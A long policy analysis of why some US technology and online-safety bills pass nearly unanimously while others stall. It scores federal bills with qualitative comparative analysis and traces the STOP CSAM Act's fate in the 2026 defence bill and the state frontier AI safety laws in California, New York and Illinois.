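On September 7, 2017, the credit bureau Equifax announced that hackers had stolen personal data, including Social Security numbers, on 143 million Americans. It later raised the figure to about 147 million. The hackers got in through a software flaw the company had failed to fix. Richard Smith, who had just resigned as chief executive, testified at four congressional hearings in three days.

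Congress had considered bills on data security and breach notices for more than a decade but had never agreed on one, partly because companies wanted a federal law to replace the state laws on breaches and state attorneys general did not. The breach gave neither side a reason to compromise. Seven weeks after it was announced, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel a federal rule that would have stopped financial companies from using arbitration clauses to keep customers out of class actions.

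Congress did pass one small measure in response. In May 2018 it required credit bureaus to let people freeze their credit files for free, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their names. The requirement was part of a bill to loosen banking rules, which passed the Senate 67 to 31 and the House 258 to 159, so we can't infer much from those votes about support for free credit freezes.

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. Facebook put the number at up to 87 million. Most of them had never used the quiz app that collected the data, but had a friend who did. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before 44 senators on April 10 and a House committee the next day. Senators introduced several privacy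 bills that month. None became law, though the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019.

Both events drew enormous attention, but neither fits Birkland's criteria well. The victims were spread across the country, and few could connect a later fraud or a changed vote to the stolen data. The Cambridge Analytica story was also not entirely new, since the Guardian had reported much of it in 2015.

California got a different result in the same months. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot. He offered to withdraw it if the legislature passed a privacy law by June 28. Companies disliked the proposed law, but a law approved by voters would have been much harder to amend. Facebook had stopped funding the campaign against the ballot measure after Zuckerberg's testimony. Legislators wrote the bill in about a week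 and passed it on the deadline with no votes against.

Congress and California's legislature were responding to the same scandal, so it cannot explain why their results differed. Mactaggart had a finished text, a fixed deadline and an alternative that companies feared more. Congress had no deadline, and its inaction left the companies no worse off.

### Routes to enactment when time is short

A leader's sponsorship is the simplest route. Kennedy's request revived a strong drug bill within weeks. Leaders can usually help a bill only where they have power, though. Ted Cruz got the Kids Online Safety Act through his Senate committee, but he can't make the Speaker of the House schedule it.

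Sponsors can also attach a proposal to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence bill. Committee leaders often collect such additions in a manager's amendment, which lets a chamber adopt many changes together. Negotiators from the House and Senate then agree on a final text, and each chamber votes on the whole. A member who dislikes one addition would have to vote against the entire bill to stop it. Congress created a national program for AI research this way, in the defence bill for 2021.

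A proposal attached to a larger bill becomes law only if negotiators keep it and the larger bill passes. If negotiators have a 50% chance of keeping it and the larger bill has a 90% chance of passing with it, the proposal has a 45% chance of becoming law. The larger bill's chances can fall suddenly for reasons unrelated to the proposal, as happened in December 2024 to the bill carrying the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

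Sponsors often aim for the lame-duck session, the weeks between a November election and the start of the new Congress in January, when recent Congresses have passed a large share of their laws. Unfinished bills are about to lapse, retiring members want to complete their work, and a party that is losing control of a chamber may accept a compromise while it can still shape one. Other members of that party may see the lame-duck session as a reason to refuse. In December 2026, shortly before Republicans were due to lose the House, the far-right House Freedom Caucus urged the party not to use its remaining power to "rubber-stamp more swamp business" (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*).

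### The Durbin-Hawley bill in December 2026

The STOP CSAM Act, Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley's bill on child sexual exploitation, depends on all of this. Victims could sue an online service or app store that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted such abuse or hosted child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, substantial risk, which is easier to prove than knowledge of the abuse itself.

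The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the STOP CSAM Act in June 2025. It had done the same in the previous Congress, as Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Reintroduce Bill Combatting Online Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) notes, but that version lapsed. A related Hawley measure, to pay for 200 more officers to find abused children, has cleared Congress, according to his office's *Hawley Measure to Fight Child Trafficking Passes House, Heads to President’s Desk*. Those officers will pursue abusers, while the STOP CSAM Act would make it easier to sue technology companies.

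On July 14, 2026, Hawley announced that he had got the STOP CSAM Act into the manager's amendment to the Senate's defence bill (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Negotiates Inclusion of STOP CSAM Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill that same day because they objected to the administration's handling of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House's defence bill did not include the right to sue.

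Durbin, who retires in January, was still hopeful in November, when he told a hearing that Congress should pass the defence bill in the closing days of the session partly because it would protect children, Mollenkamp reported. Privacy groups wanted the negotiators to remove the STOP CSAM Act because they expect companies to weaken encryption so that victims have less reason to sue them. Mullin (2026), in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote*, also objected to the route, because adding the act to the final defence bill would "sharply limit debate and changes". That is a fair complaint about a disputed liability rule, although the sponsors could reply that a Senate committee has approved the act twice.

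The defence bill then became part of a larger dispute. Federal funding was due to run out on December 11. On December 3, Senate majority leader John Thune took a first step toward combining temporary funding, the defence bill and other year-end measures (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). Four days later, Thune told the Senate that it was "out of time" to pass the bills one by one, and the Senate called off a procedural vote planned for that evening.

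House leaders preferred a smaller bill, and on December 8 they released a plan to fund the government until March 19, 2027, without the defence bill. They said the Senate's package could not pass the House, where some Republicans object to any giant year-end bill. Speaker Mike Johnson said the plan did not rule out the Senate's "ongoing work" (Rosenberg (2026), in *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*).

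The U.S. House of Representatives' new text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is also dated December 8. Its nine divisions include one on water projects, one on forests and a last one named "Other Matters", where a measure like Durbin and Hawley's would normally go if the negotiators kept it. Neither chamber had voted on a final defence bill by then.

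Congress has passed a defence bill for 65 years in a row, so this one will very probably become law in some form. The STOP CSAM Act's chances are much lower. The House left the right to sue out of its version, and negotiators who need a quick agreement have an obvious reason to drop a provision that only one chamber wants. The Act's two unanimous committee votes do little to prevent that.

### Signs that a window is open or closing

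Kingdon gave several reasons why policy windows close. People may feel that they have dealt with the problem, or they may have tried to act, failed and moved on. The event that opened the window may drop out of the news, or the people who cared most may leave office. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal ready. An observer can look for most of these before the outcome is known.

| Where to look | Signs of an open window | Signs that it is closing |
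|---|---|---|
| Text | Rival sponsors merge their bills | New bills on the same harm keep appearing |
| Leaders | A leader in each chamber sets a date for a vote | Leaders promise action without a date, or cancel a vote |
| Companies | They stop opposing the bill and ask for specific edits | They go back to opposing the whole bill |
| Attention | New cases appear, or investigators establish the cause | A settlement or a minor law lets members say they have acted |
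| Calendar | Both chambers' negotiators agree to put the bill in a must-pass bill | The sponsor is retiring, or the session has only weeks left |

A scheduled vote on a published text is stronger evidence of a bill's prospects than speeches are, because a leader has committed scarce time to it and will be embarrassed if it fails. After a disaster, nearly every legislator says something must change, so such statements don't distinguish thalidomide from Equifax.

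Some signs are ambiguous. Hearings can prepare a bill for a vote or let members express anger without passing anything. A deadline can force a compromise or make negotiators drop whatever is still in dispute. The signs for the Kids Online Safety Act were mixed in August 2026, when it won committee approval but Meta's settlement gave members a reason to think the problem was less urgent.

A bill that misses one chance to pass can also get another, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did in 2025. Congress will write another defence bill in 2027, but Durbin will have retired and Democrats will run the House, with new committee chairs. A forecast about the STOP CSAM Act therefore needs a date, because its chances of becoming law by early January 2027 may be quite different from its chances by the end of 2028.

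## Scoring past bills on all the conditions together

Each of the six conditions described earlier seems to have helped some bills, but most also appeared in bills that stalled. Scoring the same bills on all six shows which conditions are common among the near-unanimous laws and rare among the failures.

The method is a simple form of qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which social scientists use when they have too many cases to compare from memory and too few for ordinary statistics. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) recommends it mainly for 10 to 50 cases. The researcher describes each case as a combination of conditions, then looks for combinations that occur with the outcome.

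### The rules

The sample is 13 federal bills, seven of which became law. It excludes the STOP CSAM Act because negotiators could still add it to the defence bill. It also excludes the states' frontier AI laws so that they can serve as a fresh test.

The outcome is a yes if the bill became law after passing both chambers nearly unanimously. A measure that became law as part of a larger bill, without its own final vote, is a no.

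The 90% cut-off separates some bills that are nearly alike. The House passed a lithium-ion battery safety bill by 365 to 42 on the same day as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of April 28, 2025* (2025). That is 89.7% in favor, and it would have been over 90% if two members had switched from no to yes.

| Condition | A bill scores yes if |
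|---|---|
| Concrete harm | At least two of the three earlier questions on concreteness get a yes |
| Identifiable victim | At least two of the three earlier questions on victims get a yes |
| Child protection | It covers only minors, or its sponsors presented it mainly as protecting them |
| Industry alignment | The main companies affected endorsed it, helped write it or publicly gave up opposing it (silence scores no) |
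| Undisputed terms | It has sponsors from both parties, and neither most of one party nor a leader who could stop it objected to a main clause |
| Open window | A finished text existed, and in the previous 18 months a scandal or other event had drawn Congress's attention to the problem or the president had asked for the bill |

The scorer should use only evidence from before the first floor vote or, if the bill never got a floor vote, from before its last action. When a bill has passed only one chamber, objections from the other chamber also count.

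### The bills and their scores

The month counts run from each bill's introduction to its signing or lapse, or to December 8, 2026 for the four bills still pending. The KIDS Act's count starts instead in March 2026, when a committee approved the bill.

| Bill | House | Senate | Months | Near-unanimous law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug amendments, 1962 | No votes against | 78–0 | 18 | Yes |
| Motor vehicle safety, 1966 | 371–0 | 76–0 | 6 | Yes |
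| Video privacy, 1988 | Voice vote | No objection | 6 | Yes |
| COPPA, 1998 | None of its own | None of its own | 3 | No (law) |
| FOSTA, 2018 | 388–25 | 97–2 | 12 | Yes |
| TRACED Act, 2019 | 417–3 | 97–1, then voice vote | 11 | Yes |
| Federal privacy bill, 2022 | None | None | 6 | No |
| KOSA, 2024 | None | 91–3 | 20 | No |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | 409–2 | No objection | 4 | Yes |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2025 | None | None | 17 | No |
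| DEFIANCE Act, 2026 | None | No objection | 19 | No |
| GUARD Act, 2026 | None | None | 13 | No |
| KIDS Act, 2026 | 267–117 | None | 9 | No |

A question mark in the next table means that a careful scorer could reasonably have chosen the other answer.

| Bill | Harm | Victim | Child | Industry | Terms | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug amendments | Yes | No | No | No? | Yes | Yes |
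| Motor vehicle safety | Yes | No | No | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
| Video privacy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COPPA | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? |
| FOSTA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes? | Yes |
| TRACED Act | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No? |
| Federal privacy bill | No? | No | No | No | No | No |
| KOSA | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
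| Algorithmic Accountability Act | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| DEFIANCE Act | Yes | Yes | No | No? | Yes? | Yes |
| GUARD Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes |
| KIDS Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Eleven of the 78 scores are doubtful, and four of those concern industry. Drug companies agreed to a weak bill in June 1962, but there is little sign that they accepted the version Congress strengthened in August. Carmakers stopped opposing mandatory standards in 1966 but still did not like them. The largest platforms endorsed FOSTA, but Ifrah Law's *Congress Passes the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking* (2018) notes that some technology companies still opposed it when it passed. Most platforms have said nothing about the DEFIANCE Act, and silence counts as a no under the rule, even though the bill mainly targets individuals.

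The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects adults as well as children. It gets a yes for child protection because its sponsors presented it as a child protection bill, as in the Senate Commerce Committee headline *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*.

The DEFIANCE Act's terms are harder to score. Its right to sue drew an objection in 2024, but Semblen notes that the bill leaves equally protective state laws in place, so it avoids a fight over preemption. KOSA's terms more clearly fail the test. The dispute continued into the next Congress, where a House subcommittee approved a bill with the same name by 13 to 10 in December 2025, with every Democrat who voted opposed (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote # 1* (2025)).

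### The arithmetic

Two fractions summarize how well a condition fits the outcomes:

- Sufficiency = near-unanimous laws with the condition ÷ all bills with the condition
- Necessity = near-unanimous laws with the condition ÷ all near-unanimous laws

Five of the six bills with industry alignment became near-unanimous laws, so industry alignment has a sufficiency score of 5/6, or 0.83. Five of the six near-unanimous laws had industry alignment, so its necessity score is also 5/6.

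| Condition | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete harm | 6/11 = 0.55 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Identifiable victim | 3/7 = 0.43 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Child protection | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Industry alignment | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Undisputed terms | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| Open window | 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Six of the 13 bills (0.46) became law with near-unanimous support, so a condition with a sufficiency score near 0.46 is almost useless for forecasting. Identifiable victims and child protection both score below 0.46, but this is not evidence that they hurt a bill. Sponsors have mostly presented the recent bills that would make technology companies redesign their products as protecting children, and those bills have stalled over the redesign.

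Rubinson and Ragin treat a necessity score below 0.9 as showing no necessary relationship, and a sufficiency score below 0.8 as substantially inconsistent. By those standards, concrete harm and undisputed terms look necessary, while only industry alignment looks sufficient, by a narrow margin. Rubinson and Ragin add that researchers with few cases often require 0.9 or more for sufficiency, which industry alignment would not meet.

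A concrete harm may be necessary only in a trivial sense, since 11 of the 13 bills had one. Hug's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* cites the example of course registration, which a student needs to get an A but which doesn't explain the grade.

Some pairs of conditions do better than any condition alone.

| Pair | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Industry alignment and open window | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
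| Industry alignment and identifiable victim | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Industry alignment and undisputed terms | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Undisputed terms and open window | 5/7 = 0.71 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Industry alignment with an open window has the best record, but it misses the drug amendments and the TRACED Act. Adding undisputed terms to industry alignment changes nothing, because every bill that the companies accepted also had undisputed terms. The two may be the same condition, since companies often accept a bill after its sponsors remove the terms the companies dislike.

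Rubinson and Ragin also advise analyzing failures separately, because failure often has causes beyond the absence of whatever causes success. All four bills with disputed terms failed, but so did the DEFIANCE and GUARD Acts, whose terms scored yes. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that a disputed clause will prevent a near-unanimous law than that removing the clause will produce such a law.

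### Changing two scores

A second scorer could reasonably decide that too many technology companies still opposed FOSTA to call the industry aligned, and that the platforms' silence on the DEFIANCE Act amounts to acceptance. Six bills would still have industry alignment, but only four of them would have become law with near-unanimous support.

Industry alignment would then score 4/6, or 0.67, on both sufficiency and necessity. Undisputed terms would score the same on sufficiency and higher on necessity. The best pair, industry alignment with an open window, would fall from 4/4 to 3/4 on sufficiency and from 4/6 to 3/6 on necessity.

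The changes would also create two contradictions, the QCA term for cases with the same conditions but different outcomes. FOSTA would have the same scores as the GUARD Act, which has not reached the floor. The DEFIANCE Act, which House leaders have never given a vote, would have the same scores as the video privacy law of 1988. The original table has no contradictions.

A different correction would raise the scores for industry alignment. If the drug companies did accept the stronger text in the summer of 1962, the condition's sufficiency would rise to 6/7, or 0.86, and its necessity to 6/6. With so few bills, a historian's judgment about that summer can change whether industry alignment looks necessary.

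### What can go wrong

The biggest problem is that the sample overrepresents famous laws and famous failures. Almost half of its bills passed nearly unanimously, whereas most bills in Congress get no vote at all. Suppose companies had also endorsed 20 bills that no committee chair ever took up. Adding those would cut the sufficiency of industry alignment from 5/6 to 5/26, or 0.19. Its necessity would stay at 5/6, because none of the 20 became law. Necessity scores are therefore more reliable here, though they still depend on which laws the sample includes. Another scorer might have added the bill on unlicensed deepfakes described in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

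Political scientists disagree about how serious such problems are. Seawright writes in *Beyond Mill* that scholars have disputed the early criticisms, which were based on selection bias, and that a newer objection is that comparing cases can establish causes only under implausible assumptions. Seawright accepts that these comparisons are weak evidence of causation but still thinks they are worth making.

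Hindsight also affects the scores. When the Senate passed KOSA by 91 to 3, many observers would have called its terms settled, and the House's inaction makes the dispute over them look more obvious now than it did then. Ideally, two people who don't know the outcomes would score each bill independently, but that is hard to arrange for bills this well known.

Six yes-or-no conditions allow 2⁶, or 64, combinations, and the 13 bills cover only ten of them. Glaesser (2022), in *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, describes such clustering as widespread in social research. The clustering matters because QCA simplifies by comparing cases that differ in one condition. The car safety and video privacy laws differ only in whether there was an identifiable victim, and both passed, so it seems sensible to conclude that a victim made no difference in that setting. The drug amendments and the DEFIANCE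 Act also differ only in this condition, but the drug amendments, which had no identifiable victim, passed, and the DEFIANCE Act, which had one, did not. Taken literally, this comparison implies that having a victim sank the DEFIANCE Act. The likelier explanation is that Republican leaders did not want to give its House sponsor a win, which is not among the six conditions.

Patterns can also arise by chance. There are 1,716 ways to pick six bills out of 13, and 43 of them include at least five of the six near-unanimous laws. A meaningless condition assigned at random to six bills would therefore do as well as industry alignment 2.5% of the time. If a researcher tried six such conditions, at least one would do as well about 14% of the time, and trying pairs of conditions would raise that further. Braumoeller (2015), in *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*,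 points out that running many tests at once produces false positives, and that standard QCA does not measure how likely a pattern is to be chance.

Other critics doubt that more careful scoring would be enough. Hug argues that QCA suits precise theories and error-free measurements, both rare in politics, and that using it to discover patterns can give dramatically misleading results. *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Arel-Bundock, 2022) found in computer simulations that the method often needs a large data set to recover even a fairly simple causal model. Rubinson and Ragin would accept part of this criticism, since they call the technique descriptive and say researchers have to return to the individual cases to find causes.

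COPPA shows the problem with scoring laws that pass inside larger bills. It counts as a failure because nobody voted on it separately, even though its sponsors had worked out the final text with the marketing and online industries and it became law in three months, faster than any other bill in the sample. Leaving it out would raise the sufficiency of industry alignment to 5/5.

Companies may support a bill only once its passage is certain. If the carmakers and large platforms, which backed down late, were not counted as aligned, industry alignment would score 3/4 on sufficiency and 3/6 on necessity. Winning over companies early therefore may not bring the same results.

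### Two laws from abroad

Laws in South Korea and Australia offer a small test on cases that played no part in the table.

In late August 2024, South Koreans learned that people were using Telegram chatrooms to make and share sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Reuters' *S. Korea to criminalize watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) describes the outcry. In the first eight months of the year, 781 victims, 288 of them minors, had asked a support center for help, according to The Korea Herald's *When adults too need protection* (2024).

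The National Assembly passed a law on September 26 by 241 to 0, with eight abstentions. It punishes possessing, buying, storing or viewing a sexual deepfake with up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment* reports that members disagreed over the word "knowingly". Some worried that without it the law could punish people who hadn't realized what the material was, while others argued that it could conflict with existing law and legal terminology. A committee kept the word, but the Assembly deleted it before the final vote, as the opposition party had proposed.

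The parties were generally not getting along. Daum's *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024) reports that they passed 70 bipartisan bills that day, but an attempt to revive bills that President Yoon Suk Yeol had vetoed failed. In November, 272 of the 273 Assembly members present voted to extend undercover investigations to digital sex crimes against adults (Viet Nam News' *Republic of Korea permits undercover probes of digital sex crimes* (2024)).

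Australia's law sets a minimum age of 16 for holding a social media account. Platforms that don't take reasonable steps to enforce it can be fined up to A$50 million. The government introduced the bill on November 21, and it cleared both houses on November 29, according to Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*. The House passed it 102 to 13 and the Senate 34 to 19, according to McGuirk's *Australia passes social media ban for children under 16*.

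The governing Labor Party and the main opposition, the Coalition, both backed the bill. InnovationAus' *Australia gets world-first social media age ban* reports that smaller parties, independents and some Coalition senators opposed it. The platforms wanted Parliament to wait until at least June 2025 for a study of age-checking technology. Newsday reports that Zoe Daniel, an independent member of Parliament, said the real aim was to make parents and voters "feel like the government is doing something about it". A late amendment barred platforms from demanding government identity documents unless they also offered another way to prove age (Swinson, Creighton-Selvay and colleagues, 2024, *Social media bill rushed through Parliament*).

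| | South Korea | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete harm | Yes | Yes |
| Identifiable victim | No | Yes |
| Child protection | No? | Yes |
| Industry alignment | No | No |
| Undisputed terms | Yes | Yes? |
| Open window | Yes | Yes? |
| Votes in favor | 100% | 89% in the House, 64% in the Senate |
| Near-unanimous law? | Yes | No |

Industry alignment correctly predicts one of the two results. The Australian platforms resisted and the vote fell short of 90%, but the South Korean law passed without any endorsement from companies, probably because it punishes people who watch deepfakes, who have no lobby. The TRACED Act had a similar advantage, since nobody would defend scam callers. "No organized group opposes the main burden" might be a better condition than industry alignment. But that condition was worded after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on other bills. The DEFIANCE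 Act would also meet it, but is still waiting for a House vote.

The "undisputed terms" condition also predicts one outcome correctly if Australia's score is a yes, and both if the objections to age checks make it a no. South Korea has the same six scores as the American drug amendments of 1962, which also passed without opposition. South Korea's National Assembly has only one chamber, which makes the match less impressive. The DEFIANCE Act also passed without objection in the one chamber that voted on it.

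Australia's bill passed Parliament eight days after it was introduced, with 64% of the Senate vote. KOSA won 97% of the vote in the US Senate but lapsed. In Australia, the government controls the lower house's agenda, and once the main opposition party agreed to support the bill, no committee chair or leader of another chamber could quietly block it.

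## State frontier AI laws, from a veto in California to a 110-0 vote in Illinois

State laws on frontier AI are a hard test for the six conditions. They aim to prevent catastrophes that have not happened, so no victims can testify, and they are not about children. None of the 13 federal bills became law with near-unanimous support without a concrete harm. But in May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a frontier AI safety bill, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Twenty months earlier, California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar aim.

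### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat in the California Senate, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies that supply the computing power to train them, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, according to the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Developers would have sent their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to turn those models off, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

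The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). In August the Assembly passed an amended version by about three to one. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives the vote as 49 to 15, but an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, gives it as 48 to 16. The same entry gives the final Senate vote as 30 to 9.

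Support in the Senate fell from 97% of votes cast to 77%, although the bill lost only two yes votes. The chamber has 40 seats, so about seven senators did not vote the first time, and almost all of them voted the second time. In California, doubts that don't show up in a lopsided early vote can turn into no votes once a bill is close to becoming law.

Many technology companies, including OpenAI, opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, which had won some amendments, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetoes ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024). The California Chamber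 of Commerce thanked him, saying the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024).

### The text that California and New York settled on

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. It has no shutdown requirement and does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

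Both objections Newsom gave for his veto also apply to SB 53, which covers only the largest models and imposes duties that do not depend on where a customer uses the model. The two bills had the same sponsor and governor, so the removal of the liability and shutdown duties explains his signature better than the reasons he gave in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores, became law in December 2025. The original version required independent audits, but the sponsors dropped them because of industry opposition (Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). Lawmakers then rewrote the act to follow California's law more closely. The table compares the resulting laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026; Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

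| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Lawsuits over violations | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

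All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. None creates a private right of action. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws' definitions and requirements as nearly identical.

### Two rival bills in Illinois

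In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported different bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. This protection would apply unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no way to enforce this. Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which required a published safety plan and incident reports (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*).

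OpenAI changed its position in May. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward consistent safety rules and had said nothing about the safe harbor. But in April a company spokesperson had defended the bill's approach without mentioning any part OpenAI didn't support. The safe harbor had drawn harsh criticism by May, so OpenAI may have been trying to limit the damage from that criticism as well as clarify its view.

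Both companies then endorsed SB 315, which grew out of the bill Anthropic had supported. The earlier version also required a child protection plan and made developers liable if their models seriously harmed a child, but the final text has neither provision. The same package included a separate bill on chatbots and suicide risk, which may be why the sponsors could leave the child provisions out of SB 315. Their absence makes it easier to tell whether a law on catastrophic risk can pass without them.

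SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). On May 11, 2026, Senate Democrats filed an amendment that replaced the bill's entire text with AI provisions. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, became its chief sponsor the next day, and a committee recommended the amendment 13 to 0 on May 13. The Senate passed the bill on May 21 and the House on May 27, 16 days after the AI text appeared (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)).

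SB 315 met the 90% test in the Senate with 91% in favor, but would have missed it if one more senator had switched to no. All five senators who voted no were Republicans, according to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Democrats hold 40 of the 59 seats, so at least 12 Republicans voted yes. The House passed the bill unanimously, but two days earlier its members had split 66 to 29 on suspending a House rule so the bill could move faster.

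### Why the audits did not break the consensus

With the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Illinois became the first state to enact the audits that New York had dropped. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent firm to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules, which include following its own published framework. The act gives auditors access to unredacted documents and forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, though it may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

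The audits were the most disputed part of the bill. At the first committee hearing, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. The sponsors then amended the bill to specify who could perform an audit, what it must cover and how to protect confidential information. They also delayed the requirement until 2028 and stated that the law created no private right of action. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that the changes reflected requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws.

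These amendments addressed Curran's complaint while keeping the audits. Sue Rezin, a Republican, joined as a chief co-sponsor on May 20, the day before the Senate vote. Curran joined on May 27, after the Senate had passed the bill and the day the House did. He called the bill "a bold first step" and said legislators would keep working on rules that also encouraged research and innovation, Governing reported. His co-sponsorship therefore cannot have won votes in the Senate, though his earlier willingness to negotiate may have. When he signed on, the bill was almost certain to become law, and the Republican leader in the House was also a co-sponsor.

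The trade group TechNet still opposed the audits on May 20, saying that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice (2026) told a House committee that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. But Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, said legislators had looked into the market and found small specialist firms and large accounting firms able to do the work, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026).

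TechNet has a point about standards, since the law requires audits to follow "generally accepted" ones and none yet exist for frontier AI safety. The delay gives auditors about a year and a half to develop them, though they may not. Some of NetChoice's other criticisms were out of date. It objected to a ban on models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to rules on children's emotional distress, but neither was in the text the House was considering.

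Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that audits would drain money from companies with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak for now because companies with less than $500 million in revenue do not need an audit. Kudon also worried that the threshold would cover more companies as the industry grew, and he complained that Illinois was departing from a framework that three states were supposed to share.

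### Why OpenAI and Anthropic supported it

Anthropic argued that the bill turned leading developers' voluntary practices into a baseline for everyone (WAND). A company that already publishes a safety framework gains from a law that makes its competitors publish one too. California's law had also been in force since January 2026, so the largest developers already had to do much of what Illinois would require, and the main new burden was the audits.

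OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism." In July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, listed the elements that OpenAI wants these laws to share: a published framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned states against "policy creep" beyond these and said that federal experts should do the technical testing. OpenAI thus supported the Illinois law partly because it hoped other states would go no further.

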